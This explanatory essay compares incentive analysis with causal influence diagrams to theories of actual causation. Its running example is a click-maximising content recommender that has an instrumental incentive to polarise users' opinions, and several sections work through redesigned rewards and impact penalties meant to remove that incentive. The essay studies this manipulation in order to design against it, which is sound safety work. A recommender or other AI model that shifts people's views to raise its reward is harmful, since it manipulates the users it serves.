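# Incentive diagrams and actual causation: what an AI agent's incentives show about a particular event

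## General and particular causal claims about an AI agent

A content recommender is an AI system that picks which posts a person sees, usually to get as many clicks as possible. Someone studying the system's design might say, "it has an incentive to change users' opinions". Someone investigating a complaint about it might say, "this post changed this user's opinion". Either claim can be true without the other, and they require different evidence.

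Researchers study incentives of this kind with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects and whose nodes include the agent's decisions and its utility (whatever it optimises). An analyst can use the graph to work out what an optimal agent might have reason to influence or respond to. Whether one post changed one opinion is a question of actual causation (also called token or singular causation), the relation between an event and the particular outcome it caused. Theories of actual causation now use much the same mathematics as incentive analysis, so people may be tempted to apply results from one to the other.

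### Types and tokens, variables and values

The two sentences differ in two ways. First, the incentive sentence is about users in general, while the other is about a single user and a single post. Philosophers call general kinds "types" and particular instances "tokens".

The other difference is between variables and values. "Users' opinions" stands for a variable, something that could turn out one way or another. "This post changed this user's opinion" links two things that actually happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) keeps the two distinctions apart in a fourfold table. It reserves the word "causation" for relations between happenings such as droughts and famines, and uses "influence" for relations between variables, such as how much someone waters a plant and how tall it grows. (The entry admits that this wording is its own convention,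 since the field has no standard one.) With a recommender in place of the plants and droughts, the table comes out like this:

| | One occasion (token) | In general (type) |
|---|---|---|
| **Causation** (values) | This political post polarised this user. | Political posts polarise people. |
| **Influence** (variables) | Which post this user saw influenced what she thought. | Which posts people see influences what they think. |

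The rows (influence and causation) draw a different distinction from the columns (general and particular), because a claim about influence can also be about a particular event. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock 2007) gives an example. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Victim drinks it and dies. If Assassin had not poisoned it, Backup would have. Whether Backup poisons the coffee influences whether Victim dies, because without Assassin's poison, Victim's death would have depended on what Backup did. But Backup's holding back did not cause the death. The claim about influence and the claim about causation are both about this one cup of coffee.

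The incentive sentence doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cells. It relies on a claim of influence, that the posts people see affect what they think, and adds that this influence affects how many clicks an optimal recommender can expect.

### A model with three variables

Comparing the two sentences requires a formalism that can express both, usually a structural causal model. It consists of a set of variables, an equation that gives each variable's value from its direct causes and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a recommender and three variables: the post *D*, the user's opinion *O* and the clicks *U*. The post influences the opinion, and both influence the clicks.

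Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let *D* = 1 if the post is political and 0 if not, *O* = 1 if the user's opinion afterwards is polarised and 0 if it is moderate, and *U* = 1 if the user clicks. Suppose that users come in three kinds:

- 30% are persuadable, and their opinion follows the post (*O* = *D*);
- 50% have polarised opinions whatever they see (*O* = 1);
- 20% have moderate opinions whatever they see (*O* = 0).

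Polarised users click on political posts and moderate users click on the others, so *U* = 1 exactly when *D* = *O*.

The model has no equation for *D* yet because we have left out the agent's policy, the rule for choosing a decision based on what the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues call a model with equations and probabilities for everything except the decision a structural causal influence model. Adding a policy turns it into an ordinary structural causal model. Here the recommender observes nothing about the user, so it can only choose how often to show political posts. If it shows them to everyone, 80% of users click, and if it shows them to nobody, 50% do, so the optimal policy is to show them to everyone.

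A context is the set of values that the background factors took on one occasion. In this model, the context is just the kind of user who was looking at the screen. The equations, the policy and the context together determine the value of every variable. For example, suppose Ana is persuadable and Ben was going to be polarised anyway. Both see a political post, end up with polarised opinions, and click.

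An intervention sets a variable by overriding its equation and leaves the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match can produce a low flame whatever the knob's setting. The meat then comes out rare instead of well done, but the gas level doesn't change, because changes pass only from causes to effects.

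A counterfactual combines a context with an intervention: keep the background factors as they were, change one variable, and work through the equations again. If Ana had seen an apolitical post, her opinion would have been moderate. Ben's would have been polarised all the same. So the post changed Ana's opinion and did not change Ben's. ("Changed" here has to mean "made different from what it would otherwise have been". Opinions also shift from one week to the next for reasons that have nothing to do with any post.)

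The platform's log has the same three entries for Ana and Ben. Of the users with that log, three in eight are like Ana (0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375).

The incentive depends on a counterfactual in which the post stays political but the user's opinion is whatever it would have been after an apolitical one. Everitt and colleagues write the resulting clicks as $U_{O_d}$ and call this a nested counterfactual, because the opinion is set to a value that itself results from a hypothetical change. In that case Ana would not click and Ben would, and the click rate over all users falls from 80% to 50%. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because the post's effect on opinion changes expected clicks under the only optimal policy. The incentive sentence is true of this recommender, while the sentence about the post is true for Ana and false for Ben.

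An event can be an actual cause of an outcome even if the outcome does not counterfactually depend on it. In the poisoned coffee example, Victim would have died even without Assassin's poison, yet nearly everybody judges that Assassin caused the death. Most of the work in developing a theory of actual causation is repairing the simple counterfactual test to handle such cases.

A more basic worry is that experiments may not settle which equations are correct. Imagine a different population in which 50% of users are persuadable, 30% are polarised whatever they see, and 20% are contrarians who end up moderate after a political post and polarised after an apolitical one. As before, 80% of users end up polarised after a political post and 50% after an apolitical one, so the incentive is the same. No experiment that assigned posts at random and counted polarised users could tell this population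 from the earlier one. But five in eight of the users with Ana's log now owe their opinion to the post, compared with three in eight in the earlier population.

The statistician Philip Dawid objected to deterministic equations on similar grounds in 2002. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) reports his argument that such equations force a modeller to specify relationships she may know nothing about, and that her choice can change the answer to a counterfactual question. In the example, his objection applies to the sentence about the post but not to the incentive sentence. Anyone who wants to say what happened to one user has to justify the equations, and average effects alone are not enough to do that.

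### Where the tools came from

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis. Ronald Howard asked in 1966 what information is worth to someone making a decision, and in work that later authors date to 1984, he and James Matheson set out diagrams with special nodes for decisions and utilities. Their arrows did not have to be causal. Structural models have a separate, older history going back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Judea Pearl's 2000 book *Causality* gave them their modern form.

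David Hume wrote in 1748 that a cause is something without which the effect "never had existed", but he made no use of the idea. David Lewis used it in his 1973 theory of singular causation, on which one event causes another if a chain of counterfactual dependence leads from the first to the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, last revised 2024), philosophers for decades kept counterfactuals for singular claims and generally analysed general claims by conditional probabilities. Structural equations now dominate the discussion of both. Christopher Hitchcock in 2001, and Joseph Halpern with Pearl in 2005, restated singular causation in terms of these equations.

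Everitt and colleagues first applied influence diagrams to AI incentives in 2019. They required every arrow to be causal and asked what could be inferred about an agent's incentives from the graph alone. Decision analysts had used the diagrams to help people make better decisions, but Everitt and colleagues wanted to predict what a system trained on a given objective would do. The 2019 version used conditional probabilities. The 2021 version replaced them with equations, which suit nested counterfactuals better, and credited this combination of diagrams and equations to an earlier proposal by Dawid.

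### Is a causal graph about types?

Philosophers disagree about what the labels "type-level" and "token-level" mark, and the graphs don't clearly belong under either. Many people still use the labels to contrast incentive analysis (type-level) with the investigation of an incident (token-level), and this usually does no harm.

Elliott Sober and Ellery Eells hold that there are two causal relations, one between types and one between tokens. Eells argued that neither is more fundamental. He pointed out that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death although nobody has ever drunk one, so the general claim can't be a summary of particular deaths. An incentive claim about a recommender that nobody has switched on can likewise be true before any post has changed anybody's mind.

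Lewis and Daniel Hausman take general causal claims to be generalisations over particular ones. Such generalisations can be loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true even though most mosquitoes don't carry it. If "political posts polarise people" works in the same way, it could be true even if most political posts polarise nobody, and we could infer little about Ana from it.

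An older tradition, which includes Hume and John Stuart Mill, treats general laws as primary and particular causes as instances of them. Flukes are a problem for this view. In Michael Scriven's example, a man reaches for his cigarettes, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. His reaching caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes doesn't cause carpet stains in general. Similarly, a post might polarise one reader because of an association that no other reader has. Finding that the post has no general tendency to polarise readers would not rule out that it polarised this one.

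Hitchcock avoids much of this. His model of the poisoning has three variables, for what Assassin does, what Backup does and whether Victim dies. They refer to particular people at a particular place and time. The model represents what he calls "token causal structure", the pattern of counterfactual dependence in one situation, rather than how poison relates to death in general. It doesn't represent actual causation either, because the graph and equations don't directly show that Assassin's act was a cause and Backup's restraint was not. He thinks token causal structure is enough for prediction and for knowing which interventions would have saved Victim. Judgements about actual causation matter when people ask afterwards who was responsible.

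McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, separates two choices that the "type-level" label does not distinguish. The first is whether the modeller assigns values to the exogenous variables, which no equation in the model determines. McDonald calls a model with these values "specific" and one without them "nonspecific". The second is how many situations the model covers, which might be a whole population or just one case. A nonspecific model can still be about one case, and it then covers the various ways that case might have gone. McDonald also remarks that hardly anyone has used these models to analyse general causation proper. Researchers instead study influence between variables, which is the natural counterpart of actual causation in this framework.

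The label still matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the formalism is much the same for type and token influence, but that a model's accuracy depends on different things in each case. On Hitchcock's account, a model of Ana's case is correct if its counterfactuals about Ana are true. The accuracy of a model of users in general depends on what interventions do to users of that kind. A platform's experiment on a million people therefore gives direct evidence about the general model but only indirect evidence about Ana's.

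Incentive claims also fit the label awkwardly because they can be quite particular. Everitt and colleagues define the incentive to control a variable relative to a "decision context", the information the agent has when it decides. (This is only part of the context in the sense used above, which includes background factors the agent can't see.) For a recommender with access to user records, the decision context could be one person's record at one moment. A claim about the incentive in that situation is about a single occasion, but it still averages over everything the record leaves out, so if Ana's record matched Ben's, the incentive would be the same for both.

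So "type-level" is little more than a convenient label. When comparing an incentive result with a claim about an incident, it is more useful to ask which facts each depends on. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it.

| Claim | Facts that settle it |
|---|---|
| The diagram admits an incentive to influence opinions. | The graph |
| This recommender has that incentive. | The graph, the equations and the probabilities of the background factors, which together determine the optimal policies |
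| This recommender, as deployed, raises the share of polarised users. | The graph, the equations, the probabilities and the policy that it actually follows |
| This post polarised this user. | The graph, the equations, the post that she saw and the context on that occasion |

The context is often the hardest of these to establish, since it consists of factors that the modeller left in the background.

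## How an incentive is read off a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues showed how to settle the first claim in that table, about what a diagram admits, from the graph alone. An analyst draws the diagram, checks which of the agent's observations could help, deletes the arrows from those that could not, and looks for paths in the remaining graph. Each of the four kinds of incentive has its own test.

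### Drawing the diagram

A causal influence diagram contains ordinary variables as well as decisions and utilities, and its arrows never form a loop. Utilities have no outgoing arrows. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. Everitt and colleagues call such variables observations and such arrows information links. Any other arrow means that one variable may directly influence another.

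A missing arrow is a stronger claim than a drawn one, because it rules out direct influence in every model with that graph. If the graph rules out an incentive, it does so because of the arrows the modeller left out. The framework also requires the background factors to be independent, so anything that affects two variables needs its own node.

A diagram can fit the data and still have the wrong arrows. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams that give the same probabilities under every policy, so an experiment that varied only the agent's policy could not distinguish them. Only one of the diagrams has an arrow from a variable *X* to the utility. If *X* does affect the utility, only that diagram shows the incentive to control *X*.

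The content recommender needs new numbers from here on, because the earlier model had every moderate user clicking on every apolitical post. The post *D* still affects the user's opinion *O*, and both affect the clicks *U*. A further node *K*, with an arrow to *O*, stands for the kind of user:

- 30% harden their opinion only if they see a political post;
- 20% end up with a hardened opinion whatever they see;
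- 50% never harden.

A user clicks on a political post if and only if her opinion is hardened. An ordinary post gets a click from 10% of users, independently of their kind and opinion. So expected clicks per user are 0.5 for a political post and 0.1 for an ordinary one, and the optimal policy for a recommender that observes nothing is to show everyone political posts.

### Testing the observations

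An observation can help the agent only if it adds to what the agent already knows about a utility that the decision affects. The test for this is d-separation, a rule for working out from a graph which variables must be statistically independent once certain others are known. The rule depends on the paths between variables, which can follow arrows forwards or backwards, and on how the arrows meet at each node on a path.

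In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), A and C can be dependent, but knowing B blocks the path between them. In a collider (A → B ← C), the path is blocked until we know B or something downstream of B. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper uses an example from Pearl in which either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. The burglar and the earthquake are independent, but if we know the alarm has gone off, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

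A path is unblocked, given a set of known variables, if every collider on it is in the set or has a descendant in it, and no other variable on the path is in the set. If no unblocked path joins two variables, the set d-separates them, and they are independent given the set in every model with that graph. If an unblocked path joins them, they are dependent given the set in at least one such model. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), which extends the 2021 paper, cites the stronger result that they are dependent in almost all such models.

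An observation *X* is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility downstream of the decision:

$$X \perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ is the set of observations and $U^D$ the set of utilities that the decision can affect. *X* is requisite if it fails this condition.

In the 2019 paper's fitness tracker example, a system recommends a calorie intake to make its user fitter. The best intake depends on how active the user is, which the system can't observe. It observes only a step count and a walking distance that another program estimates from the step count alone. The step count is requisite because the path from it back to physical activity and on to fitness is unblocked. Every path from the estimated distance back to physical activity passes through the step count, which the system observes, so the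 distance is nonrequisite.

For larger graphs, Everitt and colleagues give a procedure that an analyst can follow by hand:

1. Mark the decision and every observation except the one under test.
2. Go forward along the arrows from the decision to a utility.
3. From that utility, walk backwards against the arrows without passing through a marked node. At any point, turn and go forwards.
4. When going forwards, turn back only on reaching a marked node.

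The observation is requisite if some walk of this kind reaches it.

Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations leaves what Everitt and colleagues call the minimal reduction of the diagram. The agent can still achieve the same expected utility after the deletion, because at least one optimal policy ignores all of those observations. One can construct such a policy from any optimal policy by picking a possible reading of the nonrequisite observations and having the agent always act as if it had seen that reading. This works because the true reading adds no information about the utility once the requisite observations are known. Other optimal policies may still use a nonrequisite observation, for instance to break a tie.

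### Value of information and response incentives

A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by knowing it before deciding. More exactly, a variable *X* that is not downstream of the decision has value of information if the agent's maximum expected utility is strictly greater with a link from *X* to the decision than without one. The graphical test is to add the link and check whether *X* is then a requisite observation.

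Suppose the recommender could see the kind of user, *K*. It would show political posts to the 50% who will end up hardened, all of whom click, and ordinary posts to the rest, 10% of whom click. That makes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 clicks per user instead of 0.5, so knowing *K* adds 0.05 clicks per user. On the graph, the path from *K* through opinion to clicks is unblocked.

A response incentive concerns what an optimal decision depends on, whether or not the agent observes it directly, whereas value of information concerns what the agent would like to know. A policy responds to *X* if setting *X* to a different value would change the decision in some context, that is, if $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$ for some value *x* and some context ε. There is a response incentive on *X* if every optimal policy responds to *X*. A diagram admits a response incentive on *X* if and only if its minimal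 reduction has a directed path from *X* to the decision.

In the recommender example, the kind of user *K* can have a response incentive without having value of information. Suppose the platform gives the recommender a reading record *R* that depends on *K* and identifies exactly those users who never harden. The recommender can now reach 0.55 clicks from the record alone. Telling it *K* as well would add nothing, since persuadable and already hardened users both get political posts anyway, so *K* no longer has value of information. *K* still has a response incentive, because if a user who never hardens had been persuadable instead, her record would have been different and so would the post.

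The diagram with the record still admits value of information for *K*, because *K* provides information about clicks that *R* does not. In this model, that information does not change the best decision. Everitt and colleagues could not take their result directly from the known theorem about d-separation, because that theorem is about dependence, which does not guarantee a better decision. They had to construct models in which the information improves the decision.

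Their example is a university that uses a system to predict applicants' grades from gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects her education and so her grade. Gender affects nothing in the diagram except the prediction, so its link to the prediction is nonrequisite and is removed. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race but none on gender. It admits no value of information for race, since the high school already provides any information about the grade that race could add. If the university stops giving the system applicants' high schools, the diagram no longer admits a response incentive on race, but it does admit value of information for race.

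Everitt and colleagues connect response incentives to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would have been the same if an attribute of the person, such as race or gender, had been different. They prove that an attribute has a response incentive if and only if every optimal policy violates this requirement for that attribute. A response incentive can also be welcome, as when the variable is a shutdown button.

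### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

A variable has value of control if the agent would gain from being able to set it. Formally, let $g^X$ be any new rule for fixing *X* from its direct causes and its background factor. There is positive value of control if

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}]$$

The left side is the best the agent can do as things stand, and the right side is the best it can do if it also chooses the rule for *X*. A diagram admits positive value of control if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from *X* to a utility. That path may run through the decision, because an agent can gain from making its own observations more informative.

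In the recommender, *K* has a value of control of 0.5. If the recommender could turn every user into one whose opinion is hardened anyway, every political post would get a click. But it can't do this, because no arrows lead from the post to the kind of user. For that reason, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object to calling value of control an incentive. On that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

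An instrumental control incentive counts only the control that the agent can exert through its decision. Its definition uses the nested counterfactual from the previous section, in general $U_{X_d}$ and for opinion $U_{O_d}$. With the new numbers, and an ordinary post as the alternative *d*, it works out like this:

| Kind of user | Share | Opinion after a political post | Opinion after an ordinary post | Clicks, $U$ | Clicks with the other opinion, $U_{O_d}$ |
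|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardens only if shown a political post | 30% | hardened | not hardened | 1 | 0 |
| Hardened anyway | 20% | hardened | hardened | 1 | 1 |
| Never hardens | 50% | not hardened | not hardened | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Both click columns are for a political post. If the post did not affect opinion but everything else about it stayed the same, clicks would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

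In general, there is an instrumental control incentive on *X*, given what the agent has observed, if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

where $\mathrm{pa}^D$ stands for the values observed. The 2021 paper does not specify which alternative decision *d* it has in mind. Carey and colleagues do in the earlier version: for every optimal policy, there must be some set of observations with positive probability, and some alternative decision, for which the two sides differ. A diagram admits the incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility. No minimal reduction is needed here, since the path starts at the decision and information links end there.

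The condition requires only a difference, in either direction. The agent doesn't have to push *X* towards any particular value, or even gain from its effect on *X*. A policy can be optimal overall even if its effect on *X* lowers the agent's utility, and that case also meets the definition.

Pearl calls the quantity being compared the natural indirect effect, which is the effect a decision has through one intermediate variable. Switching everyone from political to ordinary posts lowers clicks by 0.4, and changing the opinions alone lowers them by 0.3. But changing only the posts, and leaving opinions as political posts would have made them, lowers clicks by the full 0.4, to 0.1. These two separate effects add up to more than the total, so dividing 0.3 by 0.4 would not tell us what share of the clicks the recommender gets by influencing people.

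Nobody can show a user a political post while giving her the opinion that an ordinary post would have left her with. Carey points out that experiments can't determine quantities that combine two incompatible situations in this way unless the modeller adds assumptions that experiments can't check. One such assumption is that the background factors are independent. Under that assumption, and given that only hardened users click on political posts, a platform can calculate the 0.2 by multiplying the share of users who are hardened after an ordinary post (0.2) by the click rate of hardened users on political posts (1), both of which it can measure.

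### Why the path test is sound, and what completeness adds

A graphical test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has that incentive. To prove soundness for instrumental control incentives, suppose the graph has no directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility. Then it has no directed path from the decision to *X*, or none from *X* to a utility, or neither.

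If no directed path leads from the decision to *X*, the decision can't affect *X*. So in every context $X_d$ is the value *X* already has, and setting *X* to that value changes nothing. If no directed path leads from *X* to a utility, changing *X* doesn't affect the utility. Either way, $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$ in every context, so their averages are equal too. The argument doesn't require the policy to be optimal.

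The argument for response incentives relies on an optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from *X* to the decision, changing *X* cannot change the decision under this policy, so not all optimal policies respond to *X*.

A test is complete if, whenever it doesn't rule out the incentive, some model with the same graph has that incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that the test is complete by constructing such a model. They take a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility, have every variable on it copy the one before, and fix everything else at zero. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its utility is the value copied to the end of the path, so the only optimal choice is 1. If *X* took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the utility would be 0, so there is an incentive to control *X*.

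That model needn't resemble the system under investigation. A path on the graph shows that the arrows alone don't rule out the incentive. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits one. He suggests that a proof might be possible, similar to the one showing that variables connected by an unblocked path are almost always dependent.

### From the graph down to one occasion

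Several steps separate a path in a diagram from what happened to one user. Each step can fail even when the previous one holds, as small changes to the recommender show.

1. *Some model with this graph.* The diagram has a path from post through opinion to clicks, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

2. *This model.* Raise the click rate on ordinary posts from 10% to 60%. The optimal policy is now to show everyone ordinary posts, and clicks on these do not depend on opinion. The incentive disappears, although the graph is the same and political posts would still harden 30% of users.

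3. *All optimal policies.* Set the rate at exactly 50%. Political and ordinary posts are now equally good. An agent that settles on political posts gets 0.3 of its clicks through opinion, but one that settles on ordinary posts gets none that way, so the definition finds no incentive. The definition is also silent about a system whose training has left it short of the optimum.

4. *An average over contexts.* Go back to 10%, but suppose that 25% of users harden only after a political post, 25% are contrarians who harden only after an ordinary one, 20% are hardened anyway and 30% never harden. Political posts get 0.45 clicks per user. With opinions as they would be after an ordinary post, the figure is again 0.45, because the contrarians replace the persuadable. There is no incentive on opinion, even though the post's effect on opinion decides whether half of the users click.

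The fourth step applies to the control incentive and, in a different form, to value of information and value of control, which compare the best averages an agent can reach. A response incentive instead requires every optimal policy to respond in at least one context, however rare. None of the four definitions fixes the context of a particular occasion.

### Side effects and impact incentives

An agent can affect a variable without gaining anything from it. If every optimal policy changes *X* but *X* does not affect the agent's utility, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on *X*. Carey introduced impact incentives to cover both these cases and the instrumental ones.

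The definition needs a baseline policy to compare with, a measure of distance between values of *X*, and a threshold above zero. There is an incentive to impact *X* if, under every optimal policy, the distance between *X* and its value under the baseline policy exceeds the threshold in at least one context. (As printed, the definition restricts *X* to variables that are not downstream of the decision. This must be a slip, because the thesis's graphical test requires *X* to be downstream.) A diagram admits an impact incentive if and only if *X* and at least one utility are downstream of the decision. *X* does not have to lie between the decision and the utility. The utility has to be downstream because otherwise every policy would be optimal, including the baseline.

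Everitt and colleagues propose redesigning the recommender so that its reward is the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. In Carey's version, the reward is the clicks the user would have given after seeing inert content that did not change her preferences. Either change removes the arrow from influenced opinion to the reward, and so removes the instrumental control incentive on opinion.

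If ordinary posts are the inert content, a political post scores 0.2 under the new reward, since only the users who are hardened anyway would click, and an ordinary post scores 0.1. The recommender therefore still shows everyone political posts, and the same 30% of users still harden. Relative to a baseline of ordinary posts, there is an impact incentive on opinion, as there was before the redesign. Carey notes more generally that such a recommender may still change what people prefer, if they would have clicked on the persuasive items anyway.

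Another remedy is an impact measure, which penalizes moving a variable away from its baseline value. Suppose the original recommender, rewarded for real clicks, loses 2 points for each user whose opinion differs from what it would have been after an ordinary post. Political posts now score 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.1 per user and ordinary posts 0.1, so the recommender switches to ordinary posts. Carey observes that the penalty itself creates an instrumental control incentive on the variable it protects. Here, the recommender has an incentive to keep opinions at their baseline, because if the post stayed ordinary but opinions were as a political post would have made them, the score would drop from 0.1 to −0.5.

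Whether an influence counts as instrumental can also depend on how the modeller draws the agent. Carey's example is a system trained by Q-learning, a method in which a learned function estimates how much reward each available action will bring. If the modeller makes reward the agent's objective, and the reward depends on the next state of the environment, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. But the modeller could instead treat the agent as the part of the system that picks the action with the highest estimate. The estimate depends only on the present state and the action, so the next state becomes a side effect, and only an impact incentive remains. Both diagrams describe the same machine, so any harmful influence on the next state could be just as finely tuned to the reward under the second as under the first.

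### Several decisions, and other limits

Everitt and colleagues' criteria apply to diagrams with a single decision. Such a diagram can represent supervised learning or a system that makes one choice per user. It can also represent a longer sequence of actions if the modeller treats the choice of the whole policy as the decision. But a recommender that shows a user one post after another makes many decisions, and its incentives at one decision can depend on what it does at the others.

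In Carey's example, a combination lock opens on 9, 9. If the agent has set the first digit to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second, because only another 9 opens the lock. If it has set the first digit to 8, the second digit makes no difference and the agent has no such incentive. So when there are several decisions, an analyst has to specify whether the incentive must exist under all policies for the other decisions or at least one, and whether to consider only optimal policies. Carey defines all four versions. He also shows that the single-decision criteria can still rule incentives out. If the test finds no incentive at one decision when every other decision is treated as an ordinary variable, none of the four versions is present there.

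If another person or system in the environment notices the agent's policy and responds strategically, influence can follow a path that the graph doesn't contain. According to Carey, this could create incentives that the single-agent criteria rule out.

All the results assume that the modeller has the arrows right. Everitt and colleagues think this is less of a problem for designed systems, because many causal relationships follow from the designer's choices about the agent and its objective. They acknowledge that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time, and that the graph can't show how strong an incentive is or which of two incentives is stronger. The arrows in the recommender's diagram would be the same if 3% of users were persuadable instead of 30%.

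Carey adds that the criteria are most useful to someone who knows which variables affect which, but not by how much. An analyst who knows less can't draw the diagram, and one who has plenty of experimental data may be able to measure a worrying property, such as unfair treatment, instead of inferring it from an incentive.

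## How to test whether one event caused another

Tests of actual causation start from a model whose equations and context are already known. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl describe a retrospective task in which we have all the relevant information about what happened and only have to pick out the causes. The investigator has to obtain that information by other means.

### The but-for test

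The simplest test, familiar from the law, is whether the outcome would have happened without the event. With a structural causal model, the investigator checks that the event and the outcome both happened, then works out what would have happened if the event's variable had taken a different value. If at least one such value would have prevented the outcome, the event is a but-for cause. The political post was a but-for cause of Ana's polarised opinion but not of Ben's.

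The test misses some obvious causes. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, gives an example that he calls "Backup". Trainee, an assassin on his first mission, shoots Victim dead. Supervisor is standing by and would have shot Victim herself if Trainee had lost his nerve. Let *T*, *S* and *V* be 1 if Trainee shoots, Supervisor shoots and Victim dies, and 0 if not. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the equations are

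$$T = 1, \qquad S = \neg T, \qquad V = T \vee S$$

Setting *T* to 0 makes *S* = 1, so *V* is still 1. Trainee's shot is not a but-for cause of the death, even though it killed Victim.

Philosophers call this preemption. One process brings about the outcome and stops another that would have done the same. In early preemption, as in "Backup", the other process never starts. In late preemption, it starts, but the first process produces the outcome before it can. Halpern and Pearl mention a legal example in which two fires advance on a house. If one burns the house down before the other arrives, they would call the first fire the cause, as would many juries, even if the second was certain to destroy the house.

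The test also fails for symmetric overdetermination, where two events are each sufficient for the outcome and neither prevents the other from taking effect. If lightning and an arsonist's match both set a forest alight, and either alone would have burned it down, neither is a but-for cause.

Lewis dealt with "Backup" by finding an event between the shot and the death. Once Trainee's bullet is in the air, Supervisor has already held back, so if the bullet had then vanished, Victim would have lived. The death therefore depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the shot. On Lewis's theory, a chain of dependence like this is enough for causation. But such chains also link some events to outcomes they plainly did not cause, and Hitchcock used two cases of this kind to argue for a different solution.

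### Active routes

Hitchcock repairs the test by holding Supervisor's inaction fixed. If Trainee had not shot, and Supervisor had still not shot, Victim would have lived. An ordinary counterfactual would let Supervisor react, since Trainee's action affects hers. Holding her inaction fixed isolates the direct influence of Trainee's shot.

The definition, which Hitchcock labels "Act", applies to a route, meaning a directed path from the cause's variable to the outcome's variable. An investigator can apply it as follows:

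1. List all the directed paths from the cause to the outcome.
2. Pick one. Find every variable that lies between the cause and the outcome on some other path but is not on this one, and hold it at its actual value.
3. Change the cause and work out the outcome again.

The route is active if some other value of the cause would change the outcome. On Hitchcock's account, one event caused another if and only if an active route connects them in an appropriate model. An appropriate model must imply no false counterfactuals and must not represent two aspects of one event as cause and effect. It should also leave out variables for possibilities too remote to take seriously, and deciding which possibilities those are is partly a matter of judgement.

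"Backup" has two routes from *T* to *V*. We test the direct route by holding *S* at 0. Changing *T* to 0 then makes *V* = 0, so the route is active and Trainee's shot caused the death. The other route runs through *S*. We hold nothing fixed when testing it, because the direct route has no variables between *T* and *V*. Changing *T* to 0 leaves *V* at 1, so this route is inactive.

In "Boulder", a boulder rolls towards Hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Let *F* = 1 if the boulder falls, *D* = 1 if Hiker ducks and *S* = 1 if he survives:

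$$F = 1, \qquad D = F, \qquad S = \neg F \vee D$$

The boulder's fall is a but-for cause of the ducking, because Hiker would not have ducked without it. The ducking is a but-for cause of his survival, because he would have died if he had not ducked. But neither route from *F* to *S* is active. If we remove the boulder and hold *D* at 1, Hiker survives. If we hold nothing fixed, he doesn't duck but still survives. The boulder did not save his life, because he would have been in no danger without it.

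"Boulder" and "Backup" have the same graph, with arrows from the first variable to the second and third, and from the second to the third. Trainee's shot caused the death and the boulder did not cause the survival, so no test that used only the graph could get both cases right. Halpern and Pearl make a similar point with two arsonists. The graph is the same whether it takes one match or two to burn the forest, and only the equation for the fire differs.

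In "Dog Bite", a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he pushes the detonator with his left hand and the bomb explodes. Hitchcock gives the push *P* three values: 0 for no push, 1 for the right hand and 2 for the left. If *D* = 1 means that the dog bites and *E* = 1 means that the bomb explodes, then *P* = 1 + *D*, and *E* = 1 whenever *P* is 1 or 2. The bite changed which hand he used, and the explosion depended on his pushing the detonator. But the bomb would still have exploded without the bite, because *P* would have been 1 instead of 2 and both values set off the bomb. There is only one route from the bite to the explosion, so no second route cancels the bite's effect.

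Both cases show that causation is not transitive along a directed path. An investigator may find that a post changed a user's opinion and that the user clicked because of that opinion. These findings do not show that the post caused the click, because a different post might have left the user with a different opinion and still led to a click.

Whether an event counts as a cause also depends on which alternatives the model includes. If the dog could also have mauled Terrorist so badly that he couldn't push the button, the bite becomes a cause of the explosion, because an alternative to it would have prevented the explosion. Hitchcock accepts this result for anyone who takes a mauling seriously as a possibility. Someone modeling a recommender similarly has to choose whether the alternative to a political post is an ordinary post or no post.

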